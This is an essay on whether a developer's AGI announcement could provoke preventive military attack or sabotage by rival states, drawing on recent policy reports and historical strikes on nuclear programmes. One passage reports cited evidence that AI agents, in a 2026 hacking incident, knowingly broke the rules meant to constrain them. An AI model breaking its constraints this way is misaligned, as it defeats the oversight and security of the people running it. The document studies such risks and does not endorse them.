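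"Evident" is a demanding standard, and METR's heavily redacted assessment of the speed-up at Anthropic does not meet it. A foreign government would also find it hard to confirm a stronger claim. But a developer could unintentionally do much to convince that government, for example by releasing several much better systems within a few months and crediting its AI with building them.

The fighting could also begin with something other than an attack on the developer. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into a war. An announcement during such a crisis would reach leaders who were already considering using force. It might persuade them that their position would only get worse, even if they would never have bombed a data centre over the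 news alone.

### Washington as the worried rival

Katzke and Futerman describe China or Russia attacking an American project. In *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published on 27 August 2026, Stokes also considered the reverse. The United States is some months ahead in the most advanced models, but he thought China might make a surprise breakthrough and come close to AGI first. He wanted Washington to plan its response in advance.

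News coverage focused on military strikes. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, wrote on the news site Futurism that Stokes had a plan to "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens" and that the report assumes AGI is inevitable. In fact, CNAS takes no position on whether AGI will arrive. To think through the consequences, Stokes supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and he doubts that it is the main goal of China's AI community.

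His nine recommendations are also milder than the headlines, and none of them calls for strikes. The closest is that the government should run an exercise to work out when and how it might step in to stop China from developing AGI. He also recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first. He wants better ways of tracking progress towards AGI, and diplomatic channels for discussing it with China.

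Stokes does discuss the strikes in the body of the report, as the most extreme of several measures that begin with diplomacy and include espionage and cyberattack. In a passage that Wilkins quotes, Stokes suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", which is close to Katzke and Futerman's point about the appeal of milder methods. He was much more worried about bombing. The French technology site Developpez.com, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes him as calling it the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. He appears to have wanted the government to study the option before a crisis forced it to choose.

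At an online event a week after publication, he said that agencies such as the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need before taking extreme measures, according to the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026). He also acknowledged that such measures could draw the two countries into a full-scale war.

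Stokes's proposals are not US policy, but they show that the argument for preventive attack appeals to at least one strategist with government experience, and that it can appeal to people in the country that is currently ahead. If the agencies did as he asked, they would have a list of evidence that might justify an attack, and would presumably check each major Chinese announcement against it.

### The replies of Hartung and Hu

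William Hartung, who studies arms issues for a non-profit in Washington called the Project on Government Oversight, flatly rejected the idea of striking Chinese data centres. He warned that it could start a war between two nuclear-armed powers, with tragic results for everyone, and thought it extremely reckless to attack buildings over how China might or might not use them in future. His objection applies to preventive attacks on AI in general. The attacker accepts a large and immediate danger to prevent something that may never happen, and much of what it destroys may have had an ordinary civilian use.

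The best-known Chinese reply came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state newspaper *Global Times*, who stressed that he was writing as a private citizen. In *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标*, Hu (2026) argued that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war. He said it should retaliate against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific and against the United States itself, using long-range missiles with conventional warheads. He wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible, because he thought the number would impress Washington.

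Hu said that he did not want a war and that firm threats were the best way to avoid one. He believed the United States might attack if it thought it could destroy the data centres without China responding in kind, so he tried to make it expect such a response. In Fearon's model, this would raise the attacker's expected cost of war. But Hu's plan would also make a limited war harder to contain. American commanders could not be sure that an approaching missile carried a conventional warhead, and would have only minutes to decide how to respond. Katzke and Futerman's imagined attacker, which hopes to keep the fighting small, would be taking a much greater risk than it realised if the other side had adopted a plan like Hu's.

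Hu returned to the subject five days later, in *胡锡进：美方是真急了，拿出要在AI领域“拼命”的那股邪劲* (2026). He granted that a think-tank report is not government policy, but he took this one as a sign of what America's strategic elite was thinking. He also cited Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who had said that week that nothing else would matter if China got ahead in AI. Hu mentioned a more innocent explanation, that Bessent was partly trying to win over Americans who did not want large data centres near their homes. He still concluded that the United States might do something extreme and that China should prepare for it.

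## The case that rivals would hold back

About a year before Stokes and Hu argued about this danger, Burdette and Demelash (2025), two researchers at RAND, reached a calmer conclusion. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they found that a preventive war over AI is unlikely in absolute terms. They asked how AGI would affect peace between states if rapid progress towards it continued, and did not try to predict when it will arrive.

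In their account, the pressure to attack depends on four things. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the list from the revised version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*:

- The shift in power that leaders expect. An attack is most likely if they believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last.
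- How effective force would be. An attack makes sense only if it would stop the state's decline.
- What force would cost.
- Whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. This includes a future in which the rival never invades but makes excessive demands once it is stronger.

The bargaining model is built on the assumption that the rising state will exploit its strength, but Burdette and Demelash treat that as a judgment governments have to make. They also think the risk of an attack falls if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because a country that is behind has time to catch up.

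They do describe leaders who might "roll the iron dice". Such leaders would have to believe both that AGI was about to leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction and that force could prevent this without starting a general war that might destroy them anyway. Few governments are likely to hold all these beliefs. Chinese leaders might expect a much stronger United States to bully them over trade or Taiwan without expecting it to destroy their country. The American and Chinese leaders also discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, according to CNAS, and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

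Karl Mueller, also of RAND, approaches the question through deterrence in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. The AI race would cause a war only if it gave some government a new motive to use force and that government then decided that force was worth the risks. Discussions of AI and war often focus on the motive, but Mueller focuses on the decision, partly because he thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident.

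Burdette and Demelash's estimate covers only war, so a rival could still steal a developer's model weights or quietly disrupt its work without proving the estimate wrong.

### Attacking to keep a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash considered three scenarios in which these pressures might lead to war. They found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. In that case, the country tempted to attack is the one that announced the advance, whereas most writing on the subject assumes that the attacker would be the country that is behind.

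Suppose an American company announces AGI and the US government believes China is a year behind. The United States can accept that its monopoly on AGI will end, negotiate an arrangement before it does, or use force to preserve it.

The four variables give reasons the leader might be more tempted to attack than its rival. The leader has seen the technology work and knows how valuable it is, while the rival has to judge an announcement from outside. The leader might also use AGI to plan the attack and defend itself against retaliation, which would make success more likely and reduce the harm to itself. Its target, the rival's project, would also be unfinished. But the leader is already in the stronger position, so it has less to fear from waiting. A single attack would probably not preserve its monopoly for long either, because the rival could rebuild.

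Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes the study to mean that countries are more likely to attack if they lead and believe the technology is immensely powerful. Mueller likewise notes that a preventive attack could appeal to a state that already had AGI and was determined to keep its advantage. Stokes's proposals do not fit this scenario, because he imagined China overtaking the United States.

Chinese leaders who heard that an American company had built AGI would have to consider whether Washington would let China build it too. If they expected an attack on their own laboratories, they would have a reason to act first, and American leaders might anticipate that. Schelling analysed this reciprocal fear, which could arise even if China had been willing to accept a temporary American lead.

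However, it may be hard to tell when a monopoly begins. CNAS treats the period in which only one country has AGI as a distinct phase of the competition, but warns that the phases could blur together if AGI does not arrive at a single, observable moment. A government that cannot tell whether it has a monopoly would struggle to justify a war to protect one.

### Why AGI might not end nuclear deterrence

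If nuclear weapons still protected both sides, the leader in AI would have much less reason to attack and its rival would have much less to fear. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, thinks the most important strategic question about AGI is whether it would break nuclear deterrence, ahead of who develops it first. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon, who set out the bargaining theory of war in 1995, argues that it would not. He uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence.

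Fearon uses North Korea to show how nuclear weapons protect a weak country. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States, 2% of China's, and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power without another great power as an ally. Now its weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous, even though the United States has thousands more warheads. American superiority has not forced it to give up its nuclear programme either. Fearon concludes that even massive economic growth from AGI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival, and would give it only limited power to coerce one.

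He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength usually decide the winner. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

A country with AGI could escape this position only by destroying its rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them, or by stopping nearly every weapon from reaching its target. Fearon thinks both are very unlikely.

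A disarming strike would have to eliminate submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps, many dependent on physical equipment, would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation in advance. Fearon therefore doubts that even a very capable AI could give leaders a reliable estimate of their chances. The defender could also add decoys and find new hiding places. If AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, for example, a country could keep its missile submarines in a large inland lake, an idea Fearon credits to Andrew Lim.

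A cyberattack on the systems that control nuclear weapons would probably have only temporary effects, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before those systems recovered. Governments already keep much of this equipment disconnected from outside networks, and Fearon expects them to isolate it more thoroughly as the threat grows.

He considers a perfect missile defence even harder to achieve than a disarming strike. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys greatly increase the number of objects a defence has to track. An effective defence would also encourage rivals to deliver nuclear weapons in other ways, such as under the sea or by smuggling. Russia is already working on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel very long distances. Its worries about American missile defences, and about the US withdrawal from the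 treaty that limited them, seem to have contributed to this work. Russia thus responded to fears for its deterrent by building a new weapon, which is some evidence that such fears need not lead to an attack.

One objection to this argument is that people cannot know what a superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues suggest that speculating about whether one could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon answers that some limits apply to any intelligence. For example, if a general chooses between two plans by tossing a coin in private, no computer can know the result before the order goes out. He adds that if we assume AGI could have any power consistent with physics, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, and racing to build it would make little sense. That is a good reason to limit speculation, but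 it does not prove that his limits are the right ones.

If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed rival can wait after an announcement, because it will still be able to retaliate next year. But nuclear threats are most credible in defence of a country's survival, so an AI advantage might still help a state seize less vital territory. He gives the example of a Chinese attempt to disable American forces in the Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. AGI might also make today's nuclear forces more vulnerable for a while, and the measures states took to protect them could create other risks. Even then, Fearon does not expect leaders to calmly plan a first strike. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

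### How the sceptics' premises look in late 2026

Delaney breaks the argument for MAIM into claims that can be disputed separately: China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence, China would respond with sabotage, and the United States would back down rather than risk a third world war. Fearon's argument undermines the first claim, since a country that can still destroy American cities is not powerless. Burdette and Demelash's finding gives reason to doubt that China's response would go as far as war. Both arguments date from 2025, and some of their premises are now more plausible than others.

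Later evidence has weakened the expectation of slow change more than the other arguments for restraint. Mueller wrote in September 2025 that he did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and that it would then take more than a few years to spread widely through major economies and armed forces. After METR's November 2026 assessment of the speed-up at Anthropic, AGI before 2030 looks much more plausible. But the assessment provides little evidence about how fast armed forces could absorb it. Fearon expects this to take time because new weapons still need factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. Burdette and Demelash expect rapid change to increase the danger, so the risk is probably somewhat higher now than when they wrote.

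AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos have also become much better at breaking into computer systems. Rendall and colleagues cite August 2026 reports by OpenAI and METR on a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems sometimes knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them. These developments should worry anyone who relies on ordinary computer security, but they are weaker evidence about nuclear command systems, which are far more isolated than a technology company's servers. However, Fearon assumes that governments will keep improving that isolation, and a government that was slow to do so might have reason to be afraid.

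Fearon allows that one power would defeat his argument, something close to mind control. If AGI could manipulate or extort a country's leaders and the people who operate its weapons, he is not sure what anyone could do about it. AI has also become more persuasive. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and others whose title states that AI systems "out-persuade expert humans". But persuading people better than an expert does is still far from controlling a military chain of command, where several people may have to act together and can check with one another.

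The core of Fearon's case has held up well. The most impressive results of 2026, such as Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, came on problems where a system can try many approaches and a computer can check the answer. In a disarming strike, the attacker gets one attempt against an opponent trying to deceive it, and failure could kill millions of people. Progress in mathematics and programming does not show that AI can overcome those difficulties.

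### Copying as an alternative to war

Mueller suggests that China might not want to stop American progress. Its leaders might be content for the United States to reach AGI first because they expect China to make better use of it. China would then prioritize espionage over an attack, which would interrupt research it hoped to exploit. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could effectively control AGI built by a private American company.

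For a country in this position, theft has clear advantages over force. A successful attack delays the developer, while a stolen system gives the thief some of the developer's capability. Governments also rarely go to war over spying. Stokes's advice that the United States prepare to steal AGI if China builds it first follows similar logic. Rendall and colleagues list Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, among those who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. They also cite an earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI* (2025), in which two of them, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, doubt that the race is winner-takes-all.

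An announcement could make copying more attractive. Other developers learn from it that a goal is achievable, and they may also get hints about the method. A rival that had been unsure where to invest might then hire researchers and build data centres.

Copying is a good substitute for war only if the rival can keep up. If AI research became fast enough, a system stolen in January might be far behind the leading developer's by June. Rival governments that expected the lead to become permanent within months might not think they had time to catch up by copying.

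The fast-follower strategy could also provoke the United States. Each success in copying American systems would shorten the American monopoly, which Burdette and Demelash think a leading country might fight to preserve. China could therefore be in danger for catching up too quickly, even if it was willing to live with an American breakthrough.

### Acting on unfounded fears

The main reply to the sceptics is that leaders act on their beliefs, even when those beliefs are wrong. Patell and Guest, though sceptical about a decisive strategic advantage, think that foreign governments might regard the risk of nuclear war as "a price worth paying" to avoid a threat to their sovereignty. Mueller agrees that beliefs and expectations about AGI matter more for stability than the technology's actual pace.

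*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants discussed how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI gave its first owner a lasting edge wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. People in an exercise do not bear the consequences of what they recommend, so this is weak evidence about what a president would do. But it does suggest that officials who believe in a first-mover advantage may also want to skip the reviews that could expose an error.

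Clark concludes from Burdette and Demelash's study that informing leaders about how powerful AI could become may be necessary for good policy, but might also make them more willing to attack. An announcement that convinces them could have the same effect.

This reply weakens Fearon's argument more than Burdette and Demelash's. Fearon explains what AGI could and could not do, and a frightened leader might never hear his explanation or might not believe it. Burdette and Demelash already base their estimate on what leaders believe. Even a government that overestimates the danger from AGI knows what nuclear weapons can do, and it would strike only if it thought that the attack would work and that it could survive the response.

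Uncertainty about AGI can also make rivals cautious. A RAND analysis of the AGI race (abstract in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*) says that this uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially powerful. But it might discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large the danger is or how soon it will arrive. Attacking a nuclear power is such a risk, so uncertainty seems more likely to delay a military strike than espionage or minor sabotage, which a government can try without risking its survival.

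### Where the two sides agree

Patell and Guest report that writers differ dramatically over how likely a preventive war is. They put Burdette and his colleagues at the low end, and Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who proposed MAIM, at the high end. Yet the two sides largely agree on what would make an attack tempting. The leaders who "roll the iron dice" in Burdette and Demelash's account closely resemble the attacker Katzke and Futerman describe, who expects superintelligence to be decisive and hopes to keep the fighting limited. The two sides disagree mostly about how likely a real government is to be in that position.

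Both sides also consider a sudden jump more dangerous than gradual progress. A country that expects to be far behind within months has little time to catch up, negotiate or protect its nuclear forces. An announcement that reveals a large and accelerating lead is therefore more worrying than one that reports another small gain.

The sceptics don't think the transition to AGI will be safe either. Michael Mazarr, a critic of MAIM, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that relations between great powers could become more volatile as superintelligence approaches. He wants them to rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience rather than threats of preventive war. Fearon worries more about AGI helping individuals and small groups to build biological or chemical weapons. He thinks this danger might give the United States and China a common interest in controlling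 the technology.

Finally, even if a war over AI is unlikely, AI developers could be attacked in a war that starts for another reason. Mueller points out that if the United States and China fought over Taiwan, either might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy and armed forces or to force concessions. Rendall and colleagues, who take the danger of preventive war more seriously, also worry about Taiwan.

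## What states did when a rival neared a decisive weapon

No government has yet had to decide what to do about a rival with superintelligence. The nearest precedent is the nuclear bomb, because many governments have learned that a rival was building one and had to choose between attacking the project and living with the result. Katzke and Futerman's account of how governments think implies that threatened states often attacked before the rival finished, while Burdette and Demelash's implies that most found the risks too high.

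### Counting wars and raids

Preemptive wars are very rare. In a 1995 article, the political scientist Dan Reiter reviewed the wars between states since 1816 and classed only three as preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967. Betts (2003) discusses the count in *Striking First* and explains that governments can seldom tell whether an opponent is mobilising to attack or only out of fear. Reiter had to judge what leaders were thinking, and historians still argue about 1914. Lists of wars also usually leave out clashes with fewer than 1,000 battle deaths, so they miss single air raids.

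This count is only mildly reassuring, because the fear about AI is mostly of preventive war. Betts considers preventive wars common, at least by the attackers' own account, since most states that attack without an immediate provocation believe they are preventing something worse. Preemptive and preventive wars together make up 19% to 33% of the 79 major wars between states since the Napoleonic Wars, depending on the definitions.

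*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. In its statistical analysis, states were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had a history of violent conflict with the country, if its government was highly autocratic, or if the two states had conflicting foreign policies. Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held states back.

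That last result seems to count against the sceptics, but the data set includes plans as well as attacks. Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but India called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Indian officials feared the world would condemn them, and that the United States refrained from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the military consequences. A government that seriously planned an attack but didn't carry it out can therefore add to the evidence that states are willing to attack.

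The study is also limited because researchers can count only the plans that governments have revealed, and its data exclude nuclear-armed targets. In 2020, Fox and colleagues re-ran Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis with the original data and code and got the same figure for the effect of earlier violent conflict, which confirms the calculation but does not test the choice of cases.

States rarely attack nuclear facilities. They did so 16 times between 1942 and 2007, mostly during wars that had already begun. The few peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime raids were less effective, because they often missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were.

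Sobek, Foster and Robison looked at armed conflict more broadly and found that the closer a state gets to a nuclear weapon, the more likely another state is to attack it. Once it has the weapon, the risk drops sharply, but not below the risk for states that never sought one.

### The American monopoly and the Soviet test

The closest match to an AI announcement may be the first nuclear one. On 6 August 1945 President Truman announced that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, revealing a weapon that no rival had. Joseph Stalin, who already knew of the project from his spies, did not attack. Two weeks after the announcement he set up a committee with sweeping powers to build a Soviet bomb, and his spies supplied much of the American design. The American monopoly also didn't stop him from blockading West Berlin in 1948 for almost a year.

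Stalin had no practical way to strike the American bomb factories, so he had little choice but to hold back. He also had less to fear than the newspapers suggested. In May 1949 a committee set up by the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

The United States, which had the bomb, thought harder about attacking than the Soviet Union did, which fits Burdette and Demelash's finding about monopolies. According to Gian Gentile, a military historian, the idea of striking first became widespread among American planners after 1945. Its advocates were often cryptic about it, because Americans saw themselves as people who never struck first. Betts names the navy secretary Francis Matthews, Senator John McClellan and General Orvil Anderson among the blunter advocates of attacking the Soviet Union in the early 1950s. The Truman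 administration disowned Matthews's remarks, and the air force removed Anderson from his post. Officials studied the idea again under Eisenhower, who worried about the cost of an endless arms race, and formally rejected it in the winter of 1954–55.

The first Soviet test came in the middle of this debate. On 9 September 1949 the director of central intelligence told Truman about abnormal radioactivity over the northern Pacific, and listed an atomic explosion in Asia as the first possible cause. William Burr of the National Security Archive recounts that the test came one to four years sooner than American analysts had expected, so it was a capability jump. The Soviet government had said nothing about the test, and the White House decided to announce it before Moscow did.

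Truman's statement of 23 September presented the Soviet atomic test as something that "was to be expected" (Truman Library, 1949). His secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told reporters that it should not surprise anyone and that the United States still wanted international control of atomic energy (Greymouth Evening Star, *American Policy*, 1949). Both men knew that the test had surprised their own experts. Because the threatened government announced the test itself, it could set a calm tone.

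The United States responded to the Soviet test with a larger arms programme, including the hydrogen bomb, which Truman ordered in January 1950. Matthews and Anderson made their best-known remarks about preventive war later that year, so the test may well have made the idea more tempting to some officials. Moral aversion to starting a war was probably the main reason the idea was rejected, and doubts that atomic bombs could win one quickly must have contributed.

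### China in 1964 and 1969

By the early 1960s American officials could see that China was close to building a nuclear bomb. Fuhrmann describes President Kennedy as deeply concerned and ready to consider force. His advisers' options included using tactical nuclear weapons and sending saboteurs from Taiwan to destroy key plants. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about limiting the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

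In September 1964, President Johnson and his advisers decided to let China test a bomb rather than launch an unprovoked attack. Two weeks later, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the public that a Chinese test might be near, which spared the administration another surprise.

China exploded its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964. In a statement the same day, it said it had built the bomb for defence and to break the nuclear powers' monopoly, promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and proposed a world summit to ban them. Johnson had decided a month earlier not to attack, so the statement's careful wording could not have influenced that decision. China could also have made the pledge whatever its intentions, so by Fearon's reasoning Washington should have learned little from it.

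Five years later, the Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities, according to Fuhrmann. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over an island in a border river in March 1969. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react to such a strike. The American government made clear it would be unhappy, and China agreed to border talks that autumn.

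China had tested a hydrogen bomb by then, but it still had few weapons and few ways to deliver them, so its arsenal did not stop the much stronger Soviet Union from considering an attack. Some historians suspect that Moscow's soundings were mainly meant to frighten China into negotiating. If so, they worked without an attack on China's nuclear sites.

### North Korea

The United States came closer to attacking North Korea before the country declared that it had a nuclear weapon than afterwards. In 1994, after inspectors found irregularities at North Korea's nuclear plants, the Clinton administration seriously considered bombing them. Fuhrmann quotes the defence secretary, William Perry, as saying later that American officials "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". North Korea then froze its programme under a deal that ended the crisis for a time.

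On 10 February 2005 North Korea declared that it had made nuclear weapons. The White House spokesman dismissed this as familiar rhetoric. On 3 October 2006 North Korea announced that it would test a bomb, which gave its enemies six days to act before the test on 9 October. Nobody attacked, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions in response to the test.

That summer, Perry and a former colleague, Ashton Carter, had publicly urged President Bush to destroy North Korea's missiles "at their test sites", as quoted in Military Strategy Magazine. They wanted to stop a long-range missile that had not yet flown, rather than weapons North Korea said it already had.

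It is hard to separate the bomb's role in protecting North Korea from that of ordinary artillery. North Korea's guns could already hit Seoul in 1994, and the prospect of heavy losses there had discouraged an attack long before its first nuclear test.

### Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria

The clearest preventive attacks were on unfinished reactors. France was building the Osirak reactor near Baghdad for peaceful purposes, under the supervision of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and Iraq had announced no weapon. Israel was worried enough to approach Iran about joint strikes as early as 1977. Iranian aircraft hit the reactor in September 1980, during the Iran–Iraq War, but did only minor damage. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The IAEA's director general condemned the attack.

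The 1981 air raid destroyed Iraq's reactor, but Betts finds it hard to say whether it slowed the Iraqi bomb programme or spurred it on. He points out that a reactor alone does not make a bomb, and that Iraq may not have been close at the time to having the other plants it would need. Within a decade, Iraq had learned to enrich uranium instead.

A 2011 study by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, using later evidence from Iraqi scientists, suggests that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme but also pushed it onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The programme also became harder to find. When the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991, some escaped damage partly because American planners did not know they existed or where they were.

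Israel's second raid, in September 2007, destroyed a reactor at al Kibar in Syria before it began operating. North Korea had helped to build the reactor, and Syria had kept it secret. Israel had first asked President Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy, but refused because attacking a country without warning or a public justification "would create severe blowback". But few leaders condemned Israel after the raid. Syria bulldozed the site and did not rebuild the reactor.

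Both countries depended on a single main facility, as Fuhrmann notes, and neither was on the verge of building a weapon. These raids are the best evidence that a preventive attack can be quick and limited, with little loss to the attacker, but they are a poor guide to attacks on a large, spread-out programme.

Israel took a slower approach to Iran. Horschig's *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* lists the cyberattacks, sabotage and killings of scientists that Israel has allegedly carried out since 2007, including the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed centrifuges for enriching uranium. The paper finds no major growth in military action against nuclear programmes since 1945, but signs of more covert activity. Israel's operations did not end Iran's programme, but for many years they did not lead to open war either, roughly as people who expect rivals to prefer sabotage would predict.

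### Attacking a weapon that did not exist

When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme left to attack. President Bush had argued that America could not wait for final proof, which might come as a mushroom cloud. In December 2002 Iraq gave UN inspectors a declaration of about 12,000 pages denying that it had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but American officials did not believe it. After the invasion, the coalition's search teams found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

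In the worked example, Iraq's earlier concealment had ruined its credibility, so its denial did little to convince other governments even though it was largely true. An AI developer that denies making a breakthrough could have similar trouble convincing a hostile government.

Prevention was only one motive for the 2003 Iraq War. American officials had other reasons to remove Saddam Hussein, and they expected a quick victory over a country weakened by 12 years of sanctions.

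### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran always denied wanting a bomb, but it did not hide its progress in enriching uranium. In April 2021 it announced that it would enrich to 60%, a short step from the roughly 90% needed for weapons, and the IAEA reported regularly on its growing stockpile. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day. On 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and a ceasefire followed two days later.

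The board's finding may have affected when Israel attacked and helped it justify the attack, but the finding cannot have caused the decision on its own, because no country plans an operation of that size overnight. The attack began while Iran and the United States were negotiating about the programme.

President Trump said that the American strikes of 2025 had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. Iran then kept inspectors away from the bombed sites, and in February 2026 Trump told Congress that Iran had restarted the programme. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, again during negotiations. American officials cited regime change, Iran's missiles and its killing of protesters as well as the need to prevent an Iranian bomb, so the war is weaker evidence about preventive motives than the 2025 strikes.

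Neither campaign settled whether Iran could still build a bomb. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants, but much of the highly enriched uranium probably survived (Murphy, *IAEA calls on Iran to 're-engage' as West pressures it with resolution*, 2026). In the same month, inspectors admitted they had no information about the stockpile (Associated Press, *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war*, 2026). By August, experts thought Iran might still have enough uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing (Ynet, *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*, 2026).

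The latest reports are no clearer. In September the IAEA reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (International Business Times, *UN Watchdog Says Iran Is Not Cooperating With Investigation Into Uranium Traces*, 2026). On 13 November The National reported that the agency had admitted it did not know exactly where an underground plant at Isfahan was, or whether it contained nuclear material (*IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026). About 441 kg of uranium remained in question. Trump said he did not need a nuclear deal, and Iranian officials refused to send the uranium abroad (International Business Times, *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant*, 2026).

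Inspectors could measure Iran's stockpile to the nearest kilogram before the attacks, but afterwards nobody outside Iran knew where it was. Fuhrmann had warned years earlier that force was much less likely to work against Iran than against Iraq or Syria, because Iran had several important sites. The attackers also faced far worse consequences than Israel did in 1981 or 2007. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at American allies across the Gulf. It also blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which caused the largest disruption ever to the world's oil supply. By November the war had cost the United States an estimated $48.3 billion in military spending.

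### Japan's decision in 1941

Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 is the strongest evidence against the view that weaker states will hold back, although it was not a response to a single weapon. In July 1940, Congress had voted to enlarge the US Navy by about 70%. Japan's fleet was about 70% as strong as the American one in late 1941, but because of this expansion, Japanese planners expected that figure to fall to 30% by 1944.

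In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off oil exports to Japan, which depended on them. The Japanese navy had fuel for about two years. Japan could satisfy Washington by pulling its troops out of China, or it could fight while it still had ships and oil. Its leaders knew that American industry was many times larger than their own, but they hoped early victories would persuade the Americans to accept a compromise. Instead, the United States fought until Japan surrendered.

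The naval law was in effect a public announcement of future strength and gave Japan a deadline. The embargo probably mattered more, since it made Japan's slow decline urgent. An AI announcement might do similar damage if it reached a country that already felt cornered, for example by tight limits on the chips it needed to catch up.

### Weaker targets without nuclear weapons

In nearly all the attacks on weapons programmes, the target was weaker than the attacker and had no nuclear weapons. Japan was an exception because its target was not weaker. Iraq was another because it attacked a country with nuclear weapons, firing missiles in 1991 at Dimona, the centre of Israel's nuclear programme, and missing. Libya had hoped to attack Dimona ten years earlier but could not find a partner.

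Non-nuclear countries have also fought nuclear-armed ones over other matters. China fought American troops in Korea in 1950, and Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973. Nuclear weapons have not deterred every war. However, these attackers wanted to recover land or keep an enemy away from their borders, and they did not threaten the other country's survival.

The pattern also reflects which countries were able to attack. Fuhrmann gives the example of Zambia, which might have feared a South African bomb in the 1970s but could hardly have destroyed the facilities alone. Many threatened countries were in the same position. Unlike most of the worried governments in the record, China and Russia have the option of attacking, because they can reach targets in the United States.

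The strikes Fuhrmann surveys on countries without nuclear weapons all targeted non-democracies. An attack on a developer in the United States would target a nuclear-armed democracy, which has no close precedent. In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), Randall Schweller claimed that no democracy had ever started a preventive war. The invasion of Iraq and the attacks on Iran make that claim hard to defend today, and they weaken any hope that democracies would never attack a rival's AI project.

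### Attacks before completion

States that attacked a weapons programme usually did so before it had produced a weapon. Examples include the attacks on Osirak, al Kibar and the Iranian plants, and the Allied campaign against a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War. This pattern agrees with Katzke and Futerman's view of when a rival would want to act, and with Sobek and colleagues' finding that danger grows as a state approaches the bomb.

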